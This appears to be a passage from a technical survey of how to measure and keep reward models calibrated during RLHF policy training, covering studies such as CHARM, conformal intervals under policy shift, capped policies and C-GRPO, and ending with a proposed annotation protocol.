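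Zhou and Biyik's study is one of the few on active reward learning that also measured calibration. After learning from up to 60 comparisons, PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE of the five methods tested. Its Brier score was second-lowest, behind an ensemble that also chose its own comparisons, presumably because the ensemble was better at separating easy comparisons from hard ones. But the calibration results cover only one task and three random seeds, with artificial labels and very small networks. On comparisons from real crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between people. They also trained policies only after the reward model was finished, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward model stays calibrated as the policy changes.

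Comparisons chosen to improve the reward model are a poor test of its calibration. If the developer labels only the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, the reward model will probably be less accurate on those pairs than on the policy's responses in general. A calibration check therefore needs a separate random sample of the policy's responses.

### Checkable answers and outside judges

Scores alone can't reveal an error that all reward models share, so a developer needs an outside standard, which doesn't always have to be a human annotator. For mathematics and programming, software can check an answer or run a set of tests. This lets the developer check thousands of the current policy's responses at every checkpoint using only computation. However, the results apply only to tasks that software can check. A reward model could be well calibrated on arithmetic and still overrate polite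 but useless advice.

Public votes are another outside standard. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with the average scores from five reward models. The two generally agreed, but the reward models gave some language models much higher scores than their ratings justified. One was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on preferences. All the overrated models had been through some form of preference optimization, as one would expect if optimization exploits errors that several reward models share.

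The correction in CHARM has four steps:

1. An overrated language model and a reference model answer the same 20,000 prompts.
2. Their Elo ratings give the share of comparisons that the overrated model should win, 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)), where O is the overrated model and R the reference model.
3. The researchers find one constant Δ that, when added to every score of the overrated model, makes its average win probability match that share.
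4. They decide which response in each pair is better using the adjusted scores, and fine-tune the reward model on the result.

For example, if the ratings imply a win rate of 40% but the reward model gives a probability of 0.7 on every prompt, Δ is −1.25.

The main benefit was on RM-Bench's chat questions, where accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9% for a Skywork reward model. Its average over the whole benchmark rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, compared with 70.0% after fine-tuning on the same pairs without the adjustment. For a reward model based on Mistral, the average was 65.2% with or without the adjustment.

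Zhu and colleagues call this calibration, but CHARM corrects a reward model's bias towards particular policies and can leave its probabilities miscalibrated. Suppose people prefer one language model's answers to another's 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the rest, so each model wins half of the comparisons overall. A reward model that predicts 20% on the first half and 80% on the second still has the correct average, so Δ is zero and CHARM makes no correction, even though the reward model's ECE is 0.6.

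Using CHARM during training would also require an Elo rating for each checkpoint, and a half-trained policy doesn't have one. A developer could collect enough votes to rate every checkpoint, but each vote compares a specific pair of responses, so it would make sense to use the votes as ordinary preference labels too.

### Which guarantees survive when the policy adapts?

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to build intervals with a guaranteed error rate, however inaccurate the underlying model is. In the simplest version, a developer takes 99 responses of known quality, sorts the reward model's errors on them by size and picks the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.8, every new score gets an interval of ±0.8. The interval contains the true quality at least 90% of the time, on average over responses, if the new response is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that all orderings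 of the 100 are equally likely. This condition holds when all 100 come independently from the same distribution.

The reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would get, so its prediction intervals can be wider for some responses than for others. Policy training then gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. On UltraFeedback, the model explained 79% of the variation in ratings among the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals. A reward model without uncertainty estimates explained 56% on a random half.

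Pan and colleagues' coverage guarantee assumes that the policy's responses are exchangeable with held-out data from the reward model's training distribution. Optimization breaks this assumption. In the worst case, the 10% of responses outside their intervals are the 10% with the highest scores, and best-of-100 sampling picks one of them more than 99.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues calibrate the intervals once, before policy training, and acknowledge that severe shift may make them less reliable. They test mainly on fixed datasets and leave fuller tests with a changing policy to future work.

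Weighting the calibration examples by π/π_ref restores the guarantee for a new policy that the developer fixed in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that coverage survives a shift in the inputs if the weights are known. However, the intervals can become useless. With 500 labelled responses, an unusual response with a weight of 72 would account for about 13% of the total weight. Because its error is unknown and its share exceeds 10%, a 90% interval would have to be infinitely wide.

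This guarantee no longer holds if the developer uses the same labels to choose the policy. Prinster and colleagues point out that a developer who estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the boldest one that looks safe tends to pick one whose risk was underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse again. Training in rounds adds another problem, because each policy depends on earlier labels and determines which responses people label next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this multistep feedback covariate shift, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that weights for individual samples don't explicitly account for the resulting dependence between samples.

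Prinster and colleagues' own method keeps a guarantee by limiting the policy. It caps how much more common any response can become:

capped policy ∝ min(π(y|x), c × π_ref(y|x))

Starting from a small c, the method raises the cap for as long as the estimated average loss stays below a chosen limit α. The estimate is deliberately cautious, because it counts the next, unseen case as the worst possible. If B is the largest possible loss, the capped policy's expected loss is then at most

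α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, relative to its size, if a different example replaced one of the calibration examples. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24.

In the running example at β = 0.5, a cap of c = 5 cuts the share of strange responses from 72% to 15%. Average true quality rises from 0.40 to 1.21, above the reference policy's 1.08. The effective sample size rises from 19 to 249.

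The guarantee covers how often the policy does something bad, not whether the reward model is calibrated. A developer could define "bad" as a response that the reward model overrates by more than one point, but would need labels good enough to identify such responses. The method also needs a stable mix of prompts and a starting policy with acceptable risk. Calculating the exact weights over several rounds takes too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. In one experiment, a small language model learned to write sequences with certain patterns while avoiding invalid ones. Over 80% of its sequences became invalid without a cap, but the cap kept the rate under control.

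Another approach is to recalibrate repeatedly during training, as Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) do in *C-GRPO*. They train language models on mathematics, science and programming problems with checkable answers. Every 50 steps, the current policy makes new attempts at 200 calibration problems, and the results determine how many attempts it makes at each training problem. Their method has no learned reward model, but it does test recalibration on a policy that keeps changing. Coverage never fell more than 0.2 percentage points below its target. (The target itself moved, because the method tolerates more errors when the policy solves fewer problems.)

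The basic guarantee in *C-GRPO* covers a fixed policy and fresh calibration problems, but the experiments reused the same problems at every checkpoint. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that reuse is safe if the error level is made stricter by dividing it among the checkpoints and possible numbers of attempts, though they didn't apply this correction in their reported runs. Recalibration took 38,400 extra answers per run, which is practical when a program checks them but would be very expensive with human annotators.

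### A measurement protocol

A developer could test whether a reward model stays calibrated during training as follows. The sample sizes are illustrative.

1. Save checkpoints of the policy at KL divergences chosen in advance, such as 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats. For best-of-n sampling, use n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead.
2. At each checkpoint, sample a response to each of 5,000 new prompts and pair it with a reference-policy response to the same prompt. Record the margin and the uncertainty of the margin.
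3. Send 1,000 random pairs to annotators, without showing them the scores or which policy wrote which response. Calculate accuracy, ECE and the Brier score.
4. Send 400 more pairs from the high-score tail, meaning the tenth of the policy's responses that score highest relative to the average reference response to the same prompt. Raw scores won't do, because each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. Calculate ECE in this tail, and also the predicted win rate minus the observed one, since ECE doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.
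5. For 200 of the random pairs, collect ten votes each. Treat the difference between the predicted probability and the share of votes as the error, and calculate its rank correlation with the uncertainty.

The correlation in step 5 has to be calculated separately for each checkpoint, because uncertainty and error can both rise during training even if the uncertain scores at any one checkpoint are no less accurate than the others. With 200 pairs, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.07, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.36, the value Gleave and Irving measured, from zero. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of people's preferences, so the measured correlation will be somewhat weaker than the true one.

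The whole protocol takes 3,200 votes per checkpoint, or 16,000 for five. The developer should calculate all the results before using any of these labels to retrain or recalibrate the reward model, and collect new labels for the next check. If the overestimate in the tail grows while overall ECE stays flat, the next batch of training labels should come mainly from the tail.
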